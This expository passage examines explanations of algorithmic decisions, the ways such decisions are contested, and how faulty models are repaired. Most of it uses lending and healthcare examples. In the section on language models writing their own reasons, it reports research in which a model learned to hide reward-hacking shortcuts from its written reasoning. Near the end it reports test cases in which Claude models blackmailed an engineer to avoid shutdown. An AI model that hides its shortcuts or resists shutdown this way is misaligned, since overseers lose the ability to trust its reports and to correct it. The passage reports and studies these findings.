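An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does. Anyone who can run the model can check this for LIME by comparing the formula's scores with the model's on similar applicants. A formula with 300 weights could be perfectly faithful and still be too complex for anyone to understand. Even an explanation that is both faithful and easy to understand may not help anyone judge whether the decision was right.

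Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give an artificial example that can be put in terms of loans. A bank knows one number about each applicant, which happens to equal their true chance of repaying, and it wants to lend to everyone above 50%. Its model is badly wrong. The model's estimate is double the true chance for applicants below 50%, but above that point it falls as fast as it rose, reaching zero for applicants certain to repay.

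An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 60% gets an estimate of 80%, so the bank lends to her, which is the right decision. LIME's formula matches the model exactly for applicants like her and uses only one fact about them. In the formula, a better value for that fact lowers her estimate, which is absurd. A reader who concluded from this that the bank should have refused her the loan would be mistaken.

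The same model also makes the opposite error. An applicant with a true 30% chance of repaying gets an estimate of 60% and receives a loan the bank should have refused. LIME's formula shows that a better input value would have raised his estimate, as a reader would expect, so nothing in the explanation looks wrong.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and has decided how much risk to accept. On their account, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid, or if accurate information about her would put her risk within the bank's limit.

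Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find mistakes by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea with three intuitions, each matched to a method. The first is that people who hardly differ should get the same decision, and a counterfactual explanation can reveal a case where they don't. The second is that a fact making repayment more likely should never count against anyone, and LIME's weights can show when it does. The third is that some facts are sufficient reason for a decision. To check this, they use *Anchors*, a method that looks for a short list of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer to similar applicants.

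One test of these explanation methods used a public set of 1,000 German credit records. A decision tree trained on the records rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 38 more. This is counterintuitive because the two applications are nearly identical and asking for more money should not help. LIME also showed that a larger request counted in the applicant's favour.

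The refusal may still have been correct. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, one of the two answers is a mistake, but it could be the approval, and the bank could remove the inconsistency by refusing both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, a conflict between a correct intuition and one of these explanations establishes only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. Most models make such errors. The result for LIME is weaker still, because the error may be a poor estimate that leads to no wrong decisions. It also requires the average squared gap between the formula and the model to be smaller than the variance that the suspicious fact contributes to the formula. Otherwise, the odd weight might come from the fitting.

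The intuition may also be wrong. A bank can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income sometimes comes from work that pays irregularly.

The German tree was a poor model. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while lending to everyone would have been correct in 70%. So the example shows what can happen, but it is little evidence of how often a serious lender's model would do the same.

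### Evidence that does better

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence, and an applicant can use any of them without understanding the model.

One is disagreement among equally good models. The bank could train a hundred networks by the same process, varying only choices that are arbitrary or equally reasonable, such as the random starting weights. Suppose 65 of them refuse the applicant and 35 accept her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 35 of the networks are wrong about her, so the process produces a wrong answer for her at least 35% of the time. The bank would have to choose the hundred at random, without regard to her application, because otherwise it could pick networks that agree with its decision.

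That figure describes the bank's process and can't show whether this particular refusal is a mistake. But unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the network it used, it has little basis for insisting on that network's answer. Even if all hundred networks agreed, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from the same records and may have picked up the same error.

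Another kind of evidence is a mistake in the bank's data about the applicant. Suppose the woman who scored 78 had already paid off £1,500 of her card debt, but the bank's file was out of date. With the correct debt of £4,500, she would have scored 84 and got the loan. The bank could reject her challenge only by doubting its own model. To make this case, she needs to see what the bank has recorded about her and have the model rerun with the correct figure.

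The last kind, *overruling evidence*, is a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and early drafts. A borrower can show, with a letter from the bank's computer department, that the bank's own computer failure caused her missed payments. Thompson worried about this sort of omission. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of extra evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes than before. In practice, the school or bank has no model that can weigh such evidence, so the student or borrower has to persuade a person.

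These remedies all assume that the bank's standards are acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections, such as the complaint that a model discriminates against a group by relying on a fact that predicts repayment. The remedies would not help an applicant refused because of her neighbourhood if her data were correct, a hundred networks agreed on the decision and she had nothing to add.

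### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about explanations, partly because they require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. By that standard the German applicant probably has grounds for a review, because a refusal that becomes an approval when someone asks for more money suggests a serious possibility of error.

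Huang and Grote also accept complaints that have nothing to do with accuracy. They imagine a job applicant called Kenji who would have been hired if he were white. Freiesleben and colleagues value counterfactuals as clues to whether a decision was correct, but Huang and Grote think this one is itself a reason to demand that the employer withdraw the decision, even if the model predicts job performance very well. They seem right, and this makes counterfactuals more useful for judging a procedure's grounds than its accuracy.

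It is difficult to give each person the counterfactual explanation they need. Kenji would have been hired if his race were different, but also if he had one more year of experience. If the extra year is the smaller change, the usual software will report it and leave out his race. An employer that wanted to hide discrimination could also choose the explanation about experience on purpose. Advice on how to do better next time has to concern things people can change, while evidence of discrimination mostly concerns things they can't, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes.

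Changing one fact at a time may not be enough. A firm's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With ten suspect facts, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Even the right counterfactual may need support from other evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs. The rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over the employers' use of personality tests. Showing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would also have to show that the disorder had lowered his score and that it was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his previous jobs supported the last point, but another applicant with an identical explanation might have no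 such reports.

In another example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has presumably picked up a link between vegan diets and low iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. His diagnosis is what they call overruling evidence, and the explanation helped by showing him that the prediction depended on his diet. He has good grounds for a review, but thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the review could still go against him because the prediction might be right for a different reason.

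The two papers agree about simple errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records wrongly show too high a debt-to-income ratio. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable than giving her a counterfactual, because a counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to include that ratio.

Huang and Grote also agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that people should be able to put their own questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want this mainly so that applicants can test how corrected facts would affect the decision. Huang and Grote would let people test any suspicion, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law, because they expect the institution's interests to conflict with the applicant's. The number of questions would have to be limited, since someone who asked enough might reconstruct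 the model or extract private information from it.

### What an explanation rules out

Suppose the refused woman pays her card debt down to £4,700, slightly below the £4,750 in her counterfactual explanation, and applies again. The explanation doesn't guarantee that she will get the loan, because it gives only one debt at which the network approves her, and a network could approve her at £4,750 but refuse her at £4,700. If she also knew that paying off debt never lowers a score, she would know that the network would approve her at any smaller debt.

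Her Shapley values are even less informative about small changes. They depend on only four scores (88, 86, 83 and 78). Any other network that produced those scores would have the same Shapley values, however it scored a debt of £5,500 or a loan of £9,000, so the values don't show whether asking for a slightly smaller loan would help her. If the reader knew that the network added one fixed amount for each pound of debt and another for each pound of the loan, the two values would be enough to work out the effect of any change in debt or loan size.

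Software computes these explanations from a finite number of model runs, so an explanation alone cannot show how the model treats an applicant the software did not try. A second model could give that applicant the opposite answer but otherwise behave the same, and the software would produce an identical explanation for both. The explanation can show the applicant's result only if the reader already knows something that rules out one of the models, for instance that the model is a weighted sum or that its scores never fall as income rises.

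This limits how far post hoc explanations can replace comprehensibility. They are most informative about new cases when people already know that the procedure has a fairly simple shape, and knowing this is part of comprehending the procedure. Designers can provide some of this knowledge by restricting the network from the start so that, for example, extra debt can never raise a score. An applicant who knew about that restriction could rely on her counterfactual even if she knew nothing else about the network.

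### What readers do with explanations

Experiments can show, in part, whether explanations help people. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about a system that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use. The system would have used facts such as age, sex, education and citizenship to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The agency would have given the normal support to people with middling chances and sent those with poor chances to a different facility. It put the system on hold after legal objections.

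Each participant followed a fictional job-seeker called Hannah through a flowchart of the whole process. Ten people read comments on the chart, ten heard the researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All participants then looked at several more job-seekers and judged whether the system's classifications were fair.

All participants gave an opinion, but those who had trouble understanding the explanation gave much less reasoning for theirs. The written version caused the most difficulty. A car mechanic who had read it called one classification fair because "I was of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who had discussed the explanation with the researcher, thought the same job-seeker's predicted chances were too low and criticised the employee who had confirmed them. The comparison is only suggestive, because each group had ten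 people, recruited in places like a café and a repair garage.

The interviews showed that explanation can help people discuss a procedure. Schmude and colleagues did not test whether participants could spot a wrong classification, and people who discuss a procedure better may still miss its errors. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake, even though the model actually used those weights. A reader of LIME's weights faces the same distractions, and LIME's formula may not match the model.

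### When the system writes its own reasons

Language models can produce explanations without a separate method. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, so a bank that used one to assess applications could read ordinary sentences about each applicant's income and debts. This text is far easier to follow than a list of weights, but its faithfulness is harder to check. The model may rely on something it never mentions, and nobody can compare a paragraph with a network as directly as they can compare two sets of scores. For this reason, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats reasoning transcripts cautiously when it investigates misbehaviour by AI models.

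Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on a small training run that had put direct pressure on such reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

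During the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. The first run did not contribute to any model in public use.

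Suppose the model takes shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 tasks at the start and, after a 26% rise, in 126 at the end. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would find about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and conclude that the problem was shrinking. Among the tasks where the model mentioned no shortcut in its reasoning, about one in 80 would have contained one at the start and about one in 20 at the end.

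Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a factor was used than that it wasn't. If a lending model writes that an applicant lives in a bad neighbourhood, the bank has a strong reason to investigate. If it writes only about income and debt, the neighbourhood may still have affected the decision. Training the model never to mention neighbourhoods might change the text without changing which applicants are refused.

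Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures such control did not yet exist. A bank could have relied on the model's reasoning without knowing how easily the model could shape it.

The bank can test its suspicion about neighbourhoods more directly by changing only the address on an application and running the model again. Since a language model may give different answers to the same question, the bank would have to run it many times with each address and compare the refusal rates. As with the queries that Huang and Grote recommend, the bank needs access to the model but does not have to trust its explanations.

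## Finding faults and repairing them

If the bank's head of lending is right, the program refuses many people who would have repaid. To fix this, someone must notice the fault, find its cause, change the program and confirm that the change hasn't broken anything else. People have often improved procedures they could not follow, and they frequently needed to understand something other than the procedure's inner workings. According to step 2, by contrast, repair requires understanding the program, and Rosenberg thought that large systems resist modification because nobody understands them well enough.

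### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that got better at checkers by playing. He reported that a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it in eight or ten hours of play.

The program searched a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as how freely each side could move. It chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program used 16 of them at a time and found their weights itself.

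In outline, the program learned after each move by comparing the score it had first given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. It moved features that were repeatedly the least useful to the back of a reserve list and replaced them with others. Its opponent was a second copy of the program, whose weights stayed fixed during each game and which took over the learner's weights when the learner won.

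Nobody had to know why any particular weight in Samuel's checkers program was right. Some of the features it used had no connection with what checkers players usually look for, and Samuel had discovered them more or less by accident. After the program had practiced for 28 games, people described it as a better-than-average player.

Modern models also improve by adjusting their weights to raise a measured score, on a much larger scale, and the engineers don't read the weights. If the bank retrains its neural network on another year of repayment records, the predictions will usually get better even though nobody understands them any better. So step 2 is false as a claim about improvement in general.

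This kind of improvement depends on a score that captures what matters. Samuel wrote that the program needed "trustworthy criteria" for measuring its performance, and he fixed one himself by programming it to count having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he had reversed the sign of that feature, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and practice would have made it better at losing them. Leaving the feature out would also have been risky, because the program learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones. It could have based its scores on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and they would have agreed perfectly even though the program was useless at checkers.

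Samuel also had to understand how the program learned. In the early games its weights fluctuated widely, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at one time or another. He traced this to several defects. When an opponent blundered, for example, the program treated the resulting gain as evidence that it had undervalued its earlier position. New features could also gain the largest weight after only a few moves. Samuel made the program learn less from its opponents' mistakes and introduced new features a quarter as often. The learner had won 16 and lost 12 of 28 games before these changes, and it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of 28 afterwards. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error affected some of the later games, but play had clearly become steadier.

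The program could not have made these repairs itself, because it could only adjust weights and swap features that Samuel had supplied. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he replaced the weighted sum with a different way of scoring positions. This and other changes greatly improved the program's play, though it still could not outplay the masters.

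### The wrong target

Everyone agrees what winning at checkers means, but for most decisions about people, someone has to choose a measurable substitute for the real goal. Retraining will not correct a bad choice. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a badly chosen substitute in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help.

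The help included dedicated nurses and extra appointments for people with complicated illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such programs to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

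Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see each patient's score, the insurance data behind it, and what happened afterwards, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

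To estimate how much this affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons why Black patients might receive less care, including difficulties with transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors'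 own biases. A model that correctly predicts lower spending on these patients will rank them as healthier than they are.

Retraining the program to predict costs more accurately would therefore have left the bias in place. Its developers had made a much less obvious version of the mistake Samuel warned about by scoring the program on a slightly wrong measure.

The researchers next trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only what each one had to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

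| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group and reduced the group's share of costs by about a quarter.

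When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the program's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

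The researchers did not need to follow the program's calculations to find or explain this fault. They noticed it because they had measures of health that did not come from the program, and they could explain it because they knew that the program predicted costs, what hospitals used it for, and why equally ill people might cost different amounts. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely get this information, and that without a program's training data, objective and method they can only guess why it produces a disparity.

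If step 2 means that people have to comprehend a model before they can improve it, this case is a strong counterexample. But the case supports a weaker version, in which people have to understand what the procedure is for and what it actually predicts.

The doctors who received referrals had information from their patients' records, but it did little to correct for the faulty scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who ended up in the program. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing that a whole group's scores are too low.

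The repair was only partial, since those 7,758 excess conditions remained. The figures come from an analysis of records because the company had not yet put a new version into use. A count of diagnosed conditions may also miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, which is a milder form of the original problem. Choosing the new target also required deciding what the program was for. A hospital that mainly wanted to reduce its spending could defend predicting costs, and the table doesn't show whether it should.

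### Looking for the cause inside the model

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign was already predicting the right target, death, so changing the target would not have corrected it. People found the fault by reading a rule. Researchers need other tools to find a similar fault in a neural network, and *interpretability* research tries to provide them.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that ordinary tests can detect a model's failures but cannot show where they come from or how to repair them in a principled way. They add that even a partial view of the mechanism can rule out some explanations. Their claim about tests seems too strong as a general rule, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the failure they studied without looking inside the model, but it fits the asthma case much better.

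Orgad and colleagues are also critical of their own field. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken, and they want researchers to state those actions precisely and test them. So far the results are mixed. *Influence functions*, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, have helped researchers find mislabelled data. In a robotics study, researchers used them to identify harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. A bank might use the same method to look for the old loan records that led its network to refuse newcomers.

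When researchers compared ways of steering language models, instructing the model or training it further often worked better than methods based on its internals. Many findings about those internals are also too obscure to use. A developer trying to fix a fault gets little help from learning that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Orgad and colleagues describe surgical repairs, which change only the parts of a model responsible for a fault, as "not yet fully practical".

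### Editing a fact

Researchers have closely studied one kind of targeted repair, changing a single fact in a language model. The obvious method is to find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding the location helps. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and 652 facts it had learned.

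To locate a fact, they used a method called *causal tracing*:

1. Give the model a prompt about the Space Needle that ends "is in the city of", and save the values it computes at each layer. In the paper's example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved values at a few neighbouring layers.
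4. See how far the probability recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time. They tested whether the edits worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact, as they should if location mattered. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved 99% of the greatest possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

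Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped predict success for one of these, but always editing the same fairly early layer still worked better than following the tracing results. An engineer can therefore change a model's output about Seattle without knowing where the model stores the original fact.

However, changing a model's answer may only hide the old information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in which they knew where the information was stored. They trained the models on the personal details of invented people, allowing those details to alter only weights they had chosen in advance, and then tried to make the models forget some of the people.

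For email addresses, the best existing method suppressed the information almost as well as a simple method that the researchers had pointed to the relevant weights. But the existing method identified those weights with an accuracy of only 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while the informed method scored 0.915. The researchers then retrained the models on a separate set of personal details and asked them again about the people whose information had been suppressed. The models revealed some of the email addresses, but revealed the fewest where the informed method had been used. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method prevented recovery equally well.

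Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store information in such a well-defined place. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that targeting particular layers did help remove selected people's identities from models that handle both images and text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes finding the location as a useful starting point, but not a sufficient analysis by itself.

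Repair is also difficult because the important parts of a model can change while engineers retrain it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, identified the 800 components of a language model that mattered most for arithmetic and retrained only those. This worked better than retraining the whole model, but retraining 800 components chosen at random worked about as well. This is probably because training shifts some of the computation to other components, including ones the researchers had kept fixed.

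Stored knowledge moves around less, and locating it was slightly more useful. When Chen and colleagues tried to remove a body of biological knowledge from a model, it got 73.6% of the questions wrong when they targeted the components they had located, and 71.6% when they chose components at random. For arithmetic, they got much better results by targeting the components that were important after a full retraining, but a developer would have to do the full retraining first to identify them.

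These findings weaken what seems the most convincing part of step 2. Engineers can often repair a neural network by adjusting it broadly, without knowing which part is faulty. Knowing exactly where the fault is matters more when the old behaviour must never return, for instance when a lender has promised to remove a customer's data from its model.

### Confirming that the repair worked

The advantage of a readable procedure is clearest after someone has changed it. The bank could fix the points table that gave people earning over £40,000 one point less than people earning £30,000 by raising the higher earners' points from 2 to 3. Anyone can then go through all 27 kinds of applicant and see that the decision changes only for high earners with one missed payment and between one and five years in their job. The bank therefore knows, without running test cases, that the change hasn't affected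 anybody else.

If the bank retrains its neural network to treat high earners better, every applicant's score may change slightly. The bank can still run the old and new versions on 100,000 past applications and list the decisions that differ, without understanding either version. If 2,000 decisions differ, someone has to work out which changes are improvements, and the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. The list also covers only the kinds of applicant on file, and the 3/*n* bound limits what the bank can conclude even from a clean result.

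Researchers who edit facts in language models check whether each edit is too narrow or too broad. After changing how a model completes "Paris is located in", they try "Paris is situated in" to see whether the edit works for another wording. They also ask which country Marseille is in, because the edit should not change that answer.

A narrow repair is easy to mistake for a complete one if the test resembles the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Anthropic's Claude models. In tests based on fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously wrong things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical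 reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The team had almost eliminated misbehaviour on those tests, but training of this kind did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this training, had a blackmail rate near zero on the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

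Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked better. Three million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of these examples improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The model trained on them also had the best overall result for misbehaviour on an audit. In the tests, the AI itself was tempted to do wrong. Because the new examples were so different from that, the improvement was better evidence that the model's behaviour had changed more generally.

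The team found the probable cause of the original fault by experimenting with the training. They had suspected that some of the training was accidentally encouraging bad behaviour, either directly or as a side effect of teaching other skills. Another possibility was that the safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the AI used software tools and acted on its own. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, and further training did not bring it back, so the team concluded that the gap was largely responsible. They also found that a model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggested that it was reverting to ideas about AI learned before its safety training, probably from science fiction.

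Like Samuel, the team had more need to understand how the system learned than how it reached any one decision. They acknowledge that they don't fully know why some of their methods work, which makes it harder to predict what the same methods will do in new settings. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

A bank that retrained its program on wrongly refused newcomers would face the same problem, so it would need to test the new version on other kinds of applicant that it had kept out of the retraining. Knowing why the program refused the newcomers would help the bank choose which kinds to test. For example, if the program had penalised newcomers for their short credit histories, the bank should also check how the new version treats young people applying for their first loan.

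## What the people affected are owed

In the cases so far, the people who checked and repaired procedures were mostly engineers, auditors and researchers. Suppose an engineer at the bank reads the whole points table, tests it on past borrowers and finds nothing wrong. The bank has done what steps 1 and 2 require, but the woman it refused still knows only that the computer turned her down.

Many philosophers and lawmakers think the bank owes her more than that. Their arguments are about *decision subjects*, the people a procedure makes decisions about, or about citizens in general, and don't depend on whether checking is intractable. For example, researchers could trace the bias in the American health program without following its calculations, but this has no bearing on whether the hospital owed patients an explanation of why they had missed out on extra help.

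If a bank owes its applicants an understanding of its decisions, that could support step 4 even if steps 1 and 2 were both false. But it would be a different requirement, because the applicant, or someone on her side, would have to understand the decision, whereas an expert's understanding could be enough for the argument from intractable checking.

### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Its real-world example is Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model for rating teachers in 2009 and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the firings. One of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

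Vredenburgh's argument has five premises:

1. People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. They want a say in what the rules are, they want to be able to plan so as to meet them, and they want to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
2. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Opaque rules and programs threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
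5. Decision-makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.

She concludes that people have a right to explanation, which they can claim from decision-makers whether or not a computer was involved.

The second premise limits the right. A person can leave a chess club whose rules baffle them, but can't easily do without credit if they need a loan to pay for an education. Vredenburgh also thinks such institutions are legitimate only if people have a real chance to follow their rules. Punishment is the clearest case, since people have no way to avoid being punished for breaking rules they could not know.

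Vredenburgh supports the fourth premise by returning to Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder who failed employers' personality tests. Behm got no explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used that evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to applicants like Behm whose fathers were not lawyers. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her for her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

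She therefore wants employers and banks to give a *normative explanation*, which states the rule and the main reasons for having it. People who want to plan ahead also need a *causal explanation* of what tends to produce the outcome the rule rewards. A borrower, for example, would learn what generally helps people repay their loans. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the output of the bank's model would change if the facts about the borrower changed, which may have little to do with whether anyone repays.

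The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, and she may not be able to follow a detailed one. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, and give people free access to experts who can help them use it. Caseworkers already do this in some welfare systems. Because they see many cases, they can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

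Her best example is an Australian program that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It divided each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the program could treat benefits from the thirteen fortnights without pay as a debt. After campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without details of how the program had handled their case.

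But one sentence describes that rule completely. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on methods that build a simpler model to imitate the complex one. She describes such explanations as possible and cheap, which Taylor would dispute. Even if simple rules match a bank's network for 95% of 10,000 applicants, the bank would be explaining its decisions to the other 500 with rules that give the opposite answer. Those 500 probably include the people with the most reason to complain.

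Vredenburgh accepts that some procedures may allow only vague and slightly inaccurate explanations, and she wouldn't ban them all. If the stakes are high and a procedure distributes harms or things people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If it distributes benefits people compete for, such as jobs, vaguer explanations may be enough as long as everyone is about equally well informed. She notes that American law treats credit more like an entitlement by requiring lenders to give the principal reasons for every adverse decision. She also thinks detailed explanations matter less where banks use a variety of scoring models, since an applicant refused under one model can apply to a bank that uses another.

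So this argument supports a requirement before deployment, but only for some procedures. The applicant doesn't have to comprehend the lending program herself if she has a free expert to help her, but the expert has to understand enough of it to tell her something true.

### When the criteria have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz challenge the premise about cost in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy, and say an explanation serves it only if it is reliable, so that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, so that someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended decision environments", where decision-makers have to discover good criteria and can't fix them in advance.

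Hiring illustrates the conflict. A company choosing the head of a new research laboratory could announce that it will count publications and years of experience, and anyone could then check its decision. But the hiring panel may realise what the job needs only while comparing candidates, and an experienced member may see promise in someone without being able to prove it to an outsider. If the panel may act only on reasons that outsiders can verify, it will have to ignore some of what it has learned. Cordasco and Véliz think that AI systems face a structurally similar trade-off.

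They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to detailed explanation, because enforcing the right would systematically make decisions worse. They still think decision-makers sometimes owe people such explanations, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

How much this matters depends on the decision. An agency that applies a benefits law doesn't have to discover the criteria, because the legislature has already set them. Lending is an intermediate case. A bank has to learn from records which facts predict repayment, but readable models often do nearly as well as opaque ones on such records, so the loss of accuracy may be small.

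A program whose first decisions are less accurate may also lead to more accurate final decisions. Suppose an opaque program makes 900 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and an explainable one makes 1,000. If the explanations help people get over 100 more mistakes reversed than they would with the opaque program, the bank ends up making fewer mistakes with the explainable one. This isn't guaranteed, because many people never challenge a decision, but a comparison of the two programs should count corrections as well as original errors.

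### Being given proper consideration

An applicant could understand exactly why a bank refused her and still have been treated badly. The bank might tell her, truthfully and clearly, that it refused her because of two missed payments, but have had no way to take into account a letter she had offered proving that the bank's own computer failure caused them.

Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people *due consideration*. This involves duties about evidence, since decision-makers can wrong people by ignoring available evidence about them or by using evidence that it is morally wrong to use. It also involves duties about what they do with the evidence, including the rule they use to turn a prediction into a decision.

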